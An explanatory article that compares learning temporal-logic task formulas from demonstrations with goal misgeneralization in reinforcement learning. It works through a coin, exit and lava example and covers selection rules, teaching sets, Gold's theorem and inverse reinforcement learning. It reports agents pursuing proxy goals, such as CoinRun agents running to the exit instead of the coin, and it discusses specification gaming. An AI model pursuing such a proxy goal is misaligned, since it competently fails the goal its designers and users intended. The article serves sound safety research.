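# Ambiguous demonstrations in temporal logic as a small model of goal misgeneralization

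## The two problems being compared

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 to check programs, and researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning later used it to specify tasks for machines. Some of them also work in the other direction, giving a program records of someone doing a task and having it search for a formula that states what the task was. Usually many formulas fit the same records, so the program needs another basis for choosing one.

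Training a neural network by reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on how well it did, and changes over many episodes to earn more. Several goals may lead to the same high-scoring behavior in training, so in a changed environment the agent may skillfully pursue a goal its designer didn't intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The two problems differ enormously in scale. A person can list every formula in a small class and check which ones fit the demonstrations, but nobody can list all the goals that fit a neural network's training.

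### Traces and temporal formulas

LTL starts from propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one moment, such as *coin* ("the agent is on the coin"), *lava* ("the agent is on lava") or *end* ("the agent is at the right-hand end of the level"). A trace records which propositions are true at each step of one episode. If an agent walks through a short video-game level and finds the coin at the right-hand end, its trace might have four steps, with no proposition true at steps 1 to 3 and both *coin* and *end* true at step 4.

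Three operators turn facts about moments into statements about a whole trace. The sign ¬ means "not".

- F p, "eventually p": p is true at some step, now or later. F *coin* means that the agent reaches the coin at some point.
- G p, "always p": p is true at every step from now on. G ¬*lava* means that the agent never touches lava.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it. ¬*lava* U *coin* means that the agent reaches the coin and stays off the lava on the way there.

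The last two examples differ once the agent has the coin. From then on, ¬*lava* U *coin* lets it go anywhere, including into lava, while G ¬*lava* still forbids lava for the rest of the episode.

These operators are commonly used in reinforcement learning. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow written specifications, builds its tasks from them. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) uses them to express familiar test problems. The mountain-car problem, in which a car has to get to the top of a hill, becomes F p, and a small grid with one good and one bad square becomes ¬q U p. Formulas can also be nested and combined. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which defines goals as LTL expressions of this kind, writes the goal of getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher as F(*kitchen* ∧ X *dishwasher*), where ∧ means "and" and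 the operator X means "at the next step".

Pnueli's logic concerns infinite sequences. Demonstrations are finite, so the relevant version is the one De Giacomo and Vardi studied in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, in which "always" means "up to the last recorded step". A demonstration that stops one step short of the lava therefore satisfies G ¬*lava* as fully as one that never went near it.

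A formula fits a demonstration when the trace satisfies it from the first step. The four-step trace above satisfies F *coin*, F *end*, G ¬*lava*, and ¬*coin* U *end*. As an instruction, the last formula would mean "get to the end, and keep off the coin until then". The person who gave the demonstration presumably meant only one of these formulas, or some combination.

### From demonstrations to a formula

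*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the inference task. The learner receives a model of how the environment responds to actions, a collection of traces from a teacher trying to carry out an unknown specification, and a class of candidate specifications. It has to return the candidate that most probably explains the traces. The paper defines a specification as the set of traces that count as success. Other methods leave out the probabilities and require a candidate that fits every demonstration. The candidates that do form the version space, which the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* defines as the part of a hypothesis space that is consistent with the examples.

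Because a specification is a set of traces, the ambiguity is easy to count. With two propositions and episodes of exactly three steps, each step has four possible combinations of true and false, so there are 4³ = 64 possible traces and 2⁶⁴ possible specifications. LTL with the operator X can express all of them. Each new demonstration of success rules out the half of the remaining specifications that exclude its trace, so ten different demonstrations still leave 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion. Exactly half of those accept any given trace that the learner has not yet seen, so in the unrestricted class the demonstrations carry no information about a new trace. Any guidance has to come from a narrower class or from a preference among its members.

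Examples of success have a further weakness, which is the focus of *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* by Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022). The formula "true" fits any set of successes because every trace satisfies it, but it conveys nothing about the task. For this reason, they call the problem of learning from successes alone ill-posed. More generally, if a formula fits, so does "that formula or X" for any X. Ruling out a formula that is too lax therefore requires an example of failure, since successes can rule out only formulas that are too strict.

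Examples of failure are often hard to collect. Roy and colleagues mention medical devices and self-driving cars, where collecting them could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* makes the same point about robots, since it can be unsafe to ask a demonstrator to drop a fragile object or crash into an obstacle so that the learner has a failure for comparison.

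The learner needs a rule for choosing among models that fit the demonstrations, and the literature has several. Roy and colleagues cap the size of the model and then look for a fitting model for which no other fitting model within the cap accepts a strictly smaller subset of the same traces. Without the cap, the search would end in a model that accepts only the demonstrations. Even with the cap, several models can meet this condition, because two models may each accept a trace that the other rejects, and the algorithm returns just one of them.

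Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the teacher with an agent that acts at random. If p is the share of demonstrations that satisfy a candidate, and q is the chance that random actions would satisfy it, the candidate's score is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

provided that p is at least q. When every demonstration satisfies the candidate, this reduces to ln(1/q). The formula "true" scores zero, because random actions always satisfy it. A candidate that random actions satisfy half the time scores about 0.7, and one that they satisfy once in a hundred tries scores about 4.6. The rule therefore leans toward things that are unlikely to happen by accident.

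Different learning rules can favor different formulas given the same data. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) use a likelihood that doubles, for each demonstration, with every extra clause in a formula that fits. Given the four-step trace, and before any prior preference is applied, this likelihood favors "F *coin* and G ¬*lava*" over F *coin* alone by two to one. A learner that prefers short formulas would choose F *coin*. More recently, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, also prefer short formulas, searching for a minimal one even when sensor faults or lost data have corrupted the traces.

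Assumptions about the demonstrator can also reduce ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator detours around lava. If the learner assumes only that the route was acceptable, a formula that never mentions lava still fits. If it assumes that the demonstrator took the shortest acceptable route, it can rule that formula out, because the formula would have allowed a shorter path. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) proves that the set of consistent formulas shrinks or stays the same as the assumed standard rises from acceptable to nearly optimal to optimal.

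### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard definition of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent is trained on a reward R, and then its environment changes in some way. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′. R expresses the intended goal, while R′ is a proxy that led to much the same behavior in training. In their best-known example, agents learned to play the game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and they still ran to the end when the coin was somewhere else.

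"Appears to optimize" is vague, and they make it precise by comparing two explanations of what the agent does. On one, the behavior comes from an agent that seeks some reward; on the other, from a device that follows a fixed policy with no goal behind it. Write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The probability of τ on the agent explanation is an average over possible rewards,

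P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · prior(R),

and its probability on the device explanation is the corresponding average over policies. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and P_agent(τ) is on average higher than P_device(τ) there.

They tested this in a small grid where the possible goals were the accessible squares. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device (lower means more probable), so they classed it as goal-directed. A policy that had memorized one path and got stuck from a new starting point had values of 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, making it slightly more probable as a device. The calculation was possible because there were few enough goals to list. Langosco and colleagues concede that in large environments a useful prior over goals is hard to define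 and the sums quickly become intractable. In their video-game experiments, they therefore watch the agent and propose a plausible proxy, acknowledging that other goals might explain the same behavior.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) gave a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. Training selects a function from a large family by its score on the training data, and two functions that score equally well there may behave differently elsewhere. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal if an observer can view the system as performing the corresponding task well, so the behavior may be consistent with several goals at once. The definition does not require the system to represent any goal internally. In a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the team wrote that the failure "can happen with any learning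 system".

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, a condition missing from the earlier definition. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, would get the system to do the task well. Suppose someone puts the coin on a ledge too high for the agent to jump to, and the agent runs past it to the end of the level. Its behavior is goal-directed and its reward is low, which satisfies the test of agents against devices. But the agent could not have reached the coin whatever its goal was, so under the stricter definition this is a failure of capability. The condition seems sensible, although it depends heavily on "a little tuning", which nobody has defined exactly.

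### Specification gaming and incompetence

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with specification gaming, in which the reward itself is wrong. If the designer wants the agent to get the coin but rewards it for reaching the end of the level, an agent that skips the coin is doing what the reward encourages. If the designer rewards getting the coin, but the coin is at the end of every training level, the reward is correct but the training data don't determine which goal it was for. Shah and colleagues call the first problem incorrect feedback and the second underspecified feedback. To tell them apart in practice, Langosco and colleagues score the agent's behavior in the new environment with the original reward. An agent that games its specification scores high, while one that misgeneralizes its goal scores low.

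The same division applies to inferring formulas from demonstrations. A demonstration may be wrong because the demonstrator slipped or a sensor misread the scene, which is the problem Fahim and colleagues address. Or the demonstrations may all be correct but too few or too similar to single out one formula. Only this second, underspecified case corresponds to goal misgeneralization.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from plain incompetence. Shah and colleagues tested an agent from other researchers' work that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order while a partner bot showed the way. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly and accumulated penalties. It earned far less than it would have by standing still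 or moving at random, which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. Both teams say they treat goal misgeneralization separately because the agent's skill takes it further toward the wrong outcome.

### How the two problems line up

Langosco and colleagues compare their finding to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward someone is pursuing from their behavior. Often the behavior does not identify the reward. They cite Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who separated two causes. The first is that some rewards differ only in form, such as when one is double the other, and lead to the same choices everywhere. The second is that rewards that differ in substance can still lead to the same behavior in every situation the observer has seen. Langosco and colleagues call the unidentifiability in their own setting "analogous". They attribute goal misgeneralization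 to the second cause, when the agent does not meet the situations that distinguish the rewards until after training.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues present their method for inferring formulas from demonstrations as a relative of inverse reinforcement learning, and one of their examples resembles goal misgeneralization. They inferred a numerical reward from demonstrations of reaching a recharging tile without touching lava. An agent maximizing that reward behaved well in the original grid, but after they removed one recharging tile, it went through the lava. They mention AI safety in passing but not goal misgeneralization, a term that did not yet exist.

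Papers in each field have compared their own problem with inverse reinforcement learning, but no published work appears to compare temporal formulas with goal misgeneralization explicitly. The table below makes that comparison, drawing on both literatures.

| A program that infers a formula | An agent trained by reward |
|---|---|
| Temporal formula | Goal |
| Version space: all formulas in the class that fit the demonstrations | All goals whose pursuit earns full reward in training |
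| Selection rule, written down by the programmer | Inductive bias of the network and its training |
| New level, where someone acts on the chosen formula | Deployment in a changed environment |

The entry on goals that earn full reward is the hardest to make concrete, but Shah and colleagues have one example where they could draw the whole set. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It assumes that she weighs three features, which are cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it searches for weights c, s and n that reproduce her choices. In both cases she took a direct night flight over alternatives with a stop. Her choices yield four inequalities, two of them identical, so the weights have to satisfy only s ≤ 3c, c + s ≤ n and s ≤ c + n. Alice's true weights, (−1, −5, −3), satisfy these and mean that she dislikes cost, stops and night flights.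 The weights (1, −5, 2) also satisfy them, but describe someone who likes expensive night flights. An assistant that settles on these weights books the worst available flight in the next test. The example involves no neural network, and the weights that fit form a region in three dimensions. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the coin game, takes up the idea of a set of goals for neural agents and proposes a learner that keeps several reward hypotheses open.

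Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. These conditions don't determine which goal the agent will learn. They argue that this depends mostly on inductive bias, meaning whether the model and the training algorithm favor the proxy, which they expect when the proxy depends on simpler features or brings reward more often along the way. Shah and colleagues add that chance also plays a part, for example through the random numbers with which training begins. A formula learner's preference for short formulas similarly affects which formula it learns, but a programmer chose that preference and can change it.

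Whether a new environment exposes the difference depends on its levels, the concrete layouts the agent meets. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Otherwise, the level is distinguishing. In a non-distinguishing level, a policy that is optimal for the intended goal need not be optimal for the proxy. For example, suppose the coin sits on the only path to the end. An agent that takes the coin and stops achieves the intended goal but fails the proxy, F *end*. The level is still non-distinguishing because no agent can reach the end without taking the coin, so training in it gives the agent no reason to give up the proxy.

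Abdel Sadek and colleagues then describe the move from training to deployment by the share of distinguishing levels, which rises from α in training to β in deployment. They focus mainly on the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one. An agent pursuing the wrong goal can then perform almost perfectly throughout training, even though nearly every level it meets in deployment is one where that goal fails.

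## A worked example: listing every formula that fits one demonstration

The simplest shift from training to deployment has one training level and one new level. If the class of formulas is small enough, a person can check every formula that fits the training data by hand and see what each would require in the new level.

### The level and the ten clauses

An agent moves freely around an open grid. Three propositions describe where it is: c means "on the coin", e means "at the exit" and l means "in lava". In the training level the coin lies on the exit square, so c and e are true at exactly the same steps. Lava lies to one side, and the agent can enter or avoid it. Reaching the coin or the exit doesn't end the episode. The learner sees one five-step demonstration. No proposition is true at the first four steps, and c and e are both true at the fifth.

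The candidate formulas are conjunctions of clauses from a list of ten. The demonstration satisfies six of them:

- F c, the agent reaches the coin;
- F e, the agent reaches the exit;
- F(c∧e), the agent is at some step on both at once;
- ¬e U c, the agent reaches the coin and hasn't been at the exit before then;
- ¬c U e, the agent reaches the exit and hasn't been on the coin before then;
- G¬l, the agent never enters lava.

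The demonstration violates the other four formulas: F l (the agent enters lava), G¬c (it never touches the coin), G¬e (it never reaches the exit) and G¬(c∧e) (it is never on the coin and the exit at the same time).

The two "until" clauses depend on details of the definition, which Roy and Huang (2026) also use for finite traces in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. For p U q to hold, q has to occur, so an agent that stands still violates ¬e U c even though it never goes near the exit. (A "weak until" drops this requirement and would change some of the counts below.) The condition on p covers only the steps before q. In the demonstration, e and c are both false at steps 1 to 4 and both become true at step 5, so ¬e U c and ¬c U e both hold. If q is true at the first step, p doesn't matter.

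A conjunction can include or omit each clause, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctions, including the empty one, which is equivalent to "true". A conjunction fits the demonstration exactly when it contains none of the four violated clauses, so the version space has 2⁶ = 64 members.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not rule out any of the 64 formulas, because every lava-free route to the shared square satisfies the same six clauses and violates the same four.

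### From 64 formulas to 24 meanings, and then to 4

Many of the 64 formulas are equivalent. The five clauses other than G¬l concern the goal and form 2⁵ = 32 conjunctions, but some clauses imply others. F(c∧e) implies both F c and F e. ¬e U c implies F c, and ¬c U e implies F e. Together, ¬e U c and ¬c U e also imply F(c∧e), because the agent must reach the coin no later than the exit and the exit no later than the coin, so it first reaches both at the same step.

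To count the meanings, it helps to sort traces by everything the five clauses can detect. There are eight kinds:

1. The agent reaches neither the coin nor the exit.
2. It reaches only the coin.
3. It reaches only the exit.
4. It reaches the coin first and the exit later, and is never on both at once.
5. It reaches the exit first and the coin later, and is never on both at once.
6. It reaches the coin first and is later on both at once.
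7. It reaches the exit first and is later on both at once.
8. It reaches both for the first time at the same step.

Two conjunctions have the same meaning if they accept the same kinds of trace. F c, for example, accepts every kind except 1 and 3, and adding ¬e U c narrows that to kinds 2, 4, 6 and 8. Comparing all 32 conjunctions this way gives 12 distinct meanings. G¬l depends only on lava, so each of the 12 can appear with or without it, for a total of 24.

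Most of these differences disappear in the training level because c and e are always true together there. The agent either reaches the shared square or doesn't, so only kinds 1 and 8 can occur. All 31 non-empty goal conjunctions therefore mean "reach the square", and the empty one requires nothing. With or without the lava clause, the 64 formulas have four meanings in all: 31 mean "reach the square", 31 mean "reach the square and avoid lava", one means "avoid lava", and one requires nothing.

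Roy and Huang call this kind of agreement equivalence relative to an environment, meaning that no trace the environment allows satisfies one formula and violates the other. In their simulated taxi example, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver them" are equivalent because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. They prove that a learner whose questions use only possible traces can identify its target up to this equivalence. It can't do better, because its questions have the same answers for any two formulas that differ only on impossible traces.

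That limit is severe in the coin level. Suppose the learner could show the demonstrator every possible trace in the training level and always get a correct yes or no. It would learn whether lava matters, and it would rule out "true" because the demonstrator would reject a trace that goes nowhere. The other 11 of the 12 goal meanings would remain.

Assuming that the demonstrator took the shortest acceptable route doesn't help much either. It rules out "true", since an agent with nothing to reach could have stayed put, but the other 11 goal meanings all have the same shortest routes in this level. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* includes a similar case, in which a demonstrator has to visit one region and then another. On one of the two demonstrated paths, the required order is also the quickest, so even a learner that assumes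 perfect efficiency can't tell from that path whether the order was part of the task. It needs the other path, on which the demonstrator takes a slower route to keep to the order.

### Separating the coin from the exit

The coin now has a square of its own. The grid is still open, so the agent can reach the coin and the exit in either order, or skip one or both, but it can never be on both at once. In the table, "coin only", for example, means that the agent reaches the coin at some point and never reaches the exit. The second column gives how many of the 32 goal conjunctions have each meaning.

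| Goal meaning | Conjunctions | Coin only | Exit only | Coin then exit | Exit then coin | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F c | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| F e | 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| F c ∧ F e | 1 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| ¬e U c | 2 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| ¬c U e | 2 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| (¬e U c) ∧ F e | 2 | no | no | yes | no | no |
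| (¬c U e) ∧ F c | 2 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| F(c∧e) | 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| F(c∧e) ∧ (¬e U c) | 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| F(c∧e) ∧ (¬c U e) | 4 | no | no | no | no | no |
| (¬e U c) ∧ (¬c U e) | 8 | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Meanings satisfied** | | **3** | **3** | **6** | **6** | **1** |

Going to the coin and then the exit satisfies six of the 12 goal meanings, and the reverse order satisfies a different set of six. Going only to the coin satisfies three, and going only to the exit also satisfies three. Those last two behaviors have only the meaning "true" in common.

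The last four meanings in the table have become impossible. The first three contain F(c∧e), and the fourth implies it. These four are a third of the goal meanings but account for 20 of the 32 goal conjunctions, because a strict condition can be written in more ways when some of its clauses are redundant. A learner that chose at random among fitting conjunctions would therefore get an impossible goal five times out of eight, compared with one time in three if it chose at random among meanings.

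No behavior satisfies any of the four impossible goals in the new level, so they share one meaning. The other eight goals all differ in meaning, which makes nine. Adding the lava clause G¬l gives each of those eight a second version but changes nothing for an impossible goal, so the total is 17, up from four before the coin moved.

Only some of these differences would lead to a failure. Suppose the intended goal is F c. An agent that achieves F c ∧ F e, ¬e U c, (¬e U c) ∧ F e or (¬c U e) ∧ F c always gets the coin, although it may do more than it needs to. An agent that pursues F e or ¬c U e may stop at the exit without the coin, as the agents in CoinRun did. An agent whose goal is "True" may do anything. If the goal is impossible, every policy fails equally, so the agent has no reason to fetch the coin. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, the new level is therefore non-distinguishing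 for four of the 11 possible proxies and distinguishing for the other seven.

### The shortest formula

A common rule is to choose the shortest formula that fits. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, call a formula minimally consistent with a set of examples if it fits them and no smaller formula does. The rule guards against overfitting. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in their survey, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, that a learner with examples of success and failure can always write a formula that merely lists the differences between them and captures no general pattern.

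Here there are only successes, so the shortest fitting formula is "true". If we exclude it, F c and F e tie. Roy and colleagues measure size by counting distinct subformulas, so F c has size 2 (c and F c), as does F e, while G¬l has size 3 (l, ¬l and G¬l). But Roy and Huang count a negated proposition as a single unit, so G¬l also has size 2 and joins the tie. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) counts the nodes in a formula's syntax tree, so a repeated part counts each time it appears.

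F c and F e tie under any measure of size that ignores the names c and e. Swapping the two letters everywhere leaves the demonstration unchanged, because both become true at the same step, and only reorders the list of ten clauses. A rule that ignores the names can therefore select only a goal meaning that the swap leaves unchanged. There are four of these: "true", F c ∧ F e, F(c∧e) and (¬e U c) ∧ (¬c U e). In the new level, the first requires nothing, the second requires a visit to both squares, and the other two are impossible to satisfy.

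A learner that has to return a single formula must break the tie. Roy and Huang list candidates from smallest to largest and order those of equal size by a fixed textual order. If that order were alphabetical, F c would come before F e, and renaming the exit from e to a would reverse the result. A learner that assigned probabilities to formulas could prefer the coin only if its probabilities treated the two propositions differently.

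### The strictest formula

Another rule is to prefer the strictest formula within a size limit. *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (Avellaneda and Petrenko, 2019) proposed this rule, with a limit on the number of states, for finite automata, simple machines that read a trace and accept or reject it. Roy and colleagues extended the rule to temporal formulas. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) describes their algorithm for automata as the state of the art.

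With no cap, the strictest of the 64 conjunctions is the one that contains all six clauses. It requires the agent to reach the coin and the exit for the first time at the same step and never to enter lava. This is a sensible description of the training level, where reaching either square means reaching both. Nothing can satisfy it in the new level, because the rule has turned that coincidence into a requirement.

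A cap changes the answer. In the size measure that Roy and colleagues use, the shortest way to write the strictest meaning is

(¬e U c) ∧ (¬c U e) ∧ G¬l,

which has size 11. A cap of 1 leaves only "true". With any cap from 2 to 10, several formulas tie as strictest, because none of them accepts only a subset of what another accepts. A cap of 2 leaves F c and F e. A cap of 4 leaves four formulas:

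- F(c∧e), which is impossible in the new level;
- ¬e U c, which sends the agent to the coin first;
- ¬c U e, which sends it to the exit first and doesn't require the coin;
- G¬l, which it can satisfy by standing still.

At a cap of 7, three formulas tie: (¬e U c) ∧ (¬c U e), F c ∧ G¬l and F e ∧ G¬l. The number of tied formulas doesn't fall steadily as the cap rises, and there is a single winner other than "true" only from a cap of 11 upward. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as balancing conciseness against specificity. In this example the result depends heavily on that balance, and the demonstration provides no basis for choosing the cap.

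When formulas tie, the search order can determine which one is chosen. One algorithm that Roy and colleagues describe starts with a formula that accepts everything and repeatedly obtains another fitting formula from a solver. If the new formula is stricter than the current one, it replaces it. If the new formula accepts a trace that the current one rejects, the algorithm adds that trace to a list of failures, which rules the new formula out. Suppose the cap is 2 and the solver finds F c before F e. When the solver then finds F e, the algorithm constructs a trace that reaches the exit but not the coin and treats it as a failure. If the solver had found F e first, the algorithm would instead have treated a trace that reaches only the coin as a failure, even though the demonstrator has not judged either trace.

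The two rules can also be combined by taking the strictest meaning that the training level can reveal, "reach the square and avoid lava", and then choosing the shortest of its 31 formulas. F c ∧ G¬l and F e ∧ G¬l tie for shortest, so this still doesn't decide between the coin and the exit.

### Labels that single out the coin

More information has to come from the new level. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, describes a method that starts from one example trace and a description in words, then shows the user a few more behaviors to judge. Roy and Huang ask for labels on traces that some candidate formulas accept and others reject. For the coin example, suppose the intended goal is F c and a teacher who knows this labels four behaviors in the new level, all of which stay out of lava.

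| Behavior shown | Label | Goal meanings left |
|---|---|---|
| Coin then exit | yes | true, F c, F e, F c ∧ F e, ¬e U c, (¬e U c) ∧ F e |
| Coin only | yes | true, F c, ¬e U c |
| Exit then coin | yes | true, F c |
| Neither | no | F c |

The number of goal meanings falls from 12 to 6, then to 3, 2 and 1. Either answer to the first question would have removed half the meanings. One version of Roy and Huang's learner looks for even splits, but it counts formulas instead of meanings. The same question splits the formulas unevenly, because only 8 of the 32 goal conjunctions accept the behavior.

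The last label has to be negative, since approved behaviors can never rule out "true".

The labels so far don't settle whether the goal includes avoiding lava, because all four behaviors satisfy G¬l. The learner needs to ask about one more behavior, in which the agent crosses lava and then gets the coin. If the label is yes, the goal is F c. If it is no, the goal is F c ∧ G¬l. The rejected trace, in which the agent reaches neither square, rules out G¬l as the whole goal because the agent avoids lava there. If the agent had entered lava in that trace, G¬l would have remained a candidate.

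Five questions is also the fewest that can work in every case, because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 possibilities and the new level has 17 meanings. Badly chosen questions could require many more. In Roy and Huang's method, each answer is certain to remove at least one meaning, so their reasoning guarantees only that 16 questions will be enough.

A teacher who knows the goal can use fewer labeled examples than a learner who has to ask. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) studies teaching sets, which are sets of labeled examples that only one formula in a class fits. Three labeled examples make up such a set for F c. The teacher can drop "coin then exit", since every goal meaning that accepts "coin only" also accepts it. The teacher can also have the agent cross lava on its way to the coin in the "coin only"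 example, so that the label "yes" rules out G¬l as well. A learner that didn't know the goal would risk getting the answer "no" for that example, and then it couldn't tell whether the lava or the missing exit was the reason.

### How much depends on the small class

The teacher never labeled "exit only", and the learner can infer that this behavior is unacceptable only because the class contains no formula with "or". If the class also included F c ∨ F e, "reach the coin or the exit", that formula would fit the original demonstration, the four labels in the table and the answer that lava doesn't matter, yet it would accept an agent that goes to the exit and ignores the coin. "Exit only" would therefore be a better negative example, since rejecting it still rules out "true" and also rules out F c ∨ F e.

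ten Cate and colleagues show that in richer classes the trouble can go much further. In a finite class, a teacher can always single out a meaning with finitely many labels, using at most one for each rival. Many natural classes of temporal formulas are infinite, and there this can fail. They prove that if a class allows every formula that one can build from at least two propositions using "until", with or without other operators, some formula in it has no finite teaching set of finite traces.

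One of their examples applies directly to F(c∧e). It uses the formula "reach the coin, then the exit, then the coin again", and so on for n visits. Since "eventually" includes the present step, an agent that is on both squares at the same step completes all n visits at once. An agent that is never on both has to alternate between them, which takes at least n steps. So for any finite set of labeled traces, if n is greater than the length of the longest trace, this formula agrees with F(c∧e) on every trace in the set.

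The same thing happens to F c if the class includes deadlines. "Reach the coin within n steps" agrees with F c on every trace of at most n steps. To rule out a deadline of a million steps, the teacher would have to approve a trace in which the agent first reaches the coin after more than a million steps, and some longer deadline would still fit that trace.

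## What can be proved about reading goals from behavior

When goals can include deadlines, a teacher who can give only finitely many labels cannot always convey the goal. Even a learner that sees infinitely many demonstrations may be unable to identify it if every demonstration is a success. E. Mark Gold proved the general result in 1967, in a paper on learning languages from examples. It is the strongest of the negative results because it holds for every possible learner. Later theorems about rewards and trained agents assume more about the learner or the data, and some are positive.

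### Gold's theorem

Gold treats a language as a set of strings, so a specification, which is a set of traces, fits the definition. A teacher picks a target language from a known class and presents an endless stream of its members. The stream can be in any order, possibly with repeats, but must include every member at least once. After each example, the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the target, although it needn't know when it has reached that point. It learns the class if it succeeds on every such stream for every target in the class.

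According to *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004), no learner can do this if the class contains an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, and also contains their union. Deadlines form such a chain. Let Dₙ mean "reach the coin within the first n steps". Every trace that satisfies Dₙ also satisfies Dₙ₊₁. The union of these languages is the language of F c, because a finite trace that reaches the coin must do so at some step.

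For any learner, the proof constructs a stream of traces on which that learner fails. The teacher starts with traces that satisfy D₁ and continues until the learner guesses D₁. If the learner never does, the teacher presents all the traces of D₁, and the learner has failed on that target. If it does, the teacher starts mixing in traces of D₂ and continues until the learner guesses D₂. The earlier traces also satisfy D₂, so the stream is still a legitimate presentation of D₂. The teacher then does the same with D₃ and each later deadline. Either the learner gets stuck at some stage and fails on that deadline, or it changes its guess infinitely often. In the second case, the teacher can arrange the stream to include every trace that reaches the coin. The stream is then a presentation of F c, but the learner never settles on F c.

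The regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize, contain chains of the same kind, and so does any class that includes them. Roy and colleagues note that Gold's result covers both finite automata and temporal formulas over finite traces.

Cognitive scientists have often cited the theorem in debates over whether children need innate knowledge to learn a language, and Johnson argues that many of them misread it. The internal structure of a language plays no part in the proof, although some of them attributed the difficulty to the complexity of grammar. Even an infinite class of languages is easy to learn if no two of them share a sentence. The theorem also covers learners with biases, which others thought it excluded, because a learner can be any function from examples to guesses. For example, a learner might drop a hypothesis when none of the sentences unique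 to it has appeared in 1,000 examples, but a teacher can defeat that rule by withholding those sentences for longer.

A bias can still help with a particular target. Johnson points out that a learner that always guesses the same language learns that language perfectly. In the deadline class, a program that always returns F c is right when the goal is F c and wrong when there is a deadline. Gold's theorem rules out a selection rule that works for every goal in the class, but not one that happens to suit the designer's intended goal.

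The theorem does not apply when the learner also sees failures. In the deadline class, a learner can guess F c until it sees a rejected trace that reaches the coin, and from then on guess the shortest deadline that fits the traces seen so far. If the true deadline is n, the stream eventually includes an approved trace that first reaches the coin at step n and a rejected one that first reaches it at step n + 1. Once the learner has seen both, it always guesses n. Gold showed that a complete stream of examples labeled as successes or failures is enough to learn the whole class of regular languages.

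A finite class of formulas can also be learned in the limit from successes alone. The learner guesses the strictest formula that accepts every trace seen so far. Eventually, the examples rule out every formula that rejects some trace the target accepts. The remaining formulas all accept at least as much as the target, so the target is the strictest of them. A cap on formula size makes the class finite, so the rule Roy and colleagues use would find the target in the limit if the target were within the cap.

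This argument doesn't help in the coin-and-exit level, even though the class of formulas there is finite. Gold's model makes the generous assumption that the learner eventually sees every trace the goal permits, but the training level can't produce some of the traces that F c permits.

### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the corresponding problem for rewards in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows how the environment works and sees a policy that is optimal for some unknown reward. The paper characterizes every reward for which that policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for an environment with finitely many states. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

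(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state, P_a gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π gives the same probabilities under the actions chosen by the policy π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows π. The inequality requires that, from every state, taking any other action for one step and then returning to π never gives a higher expected total.

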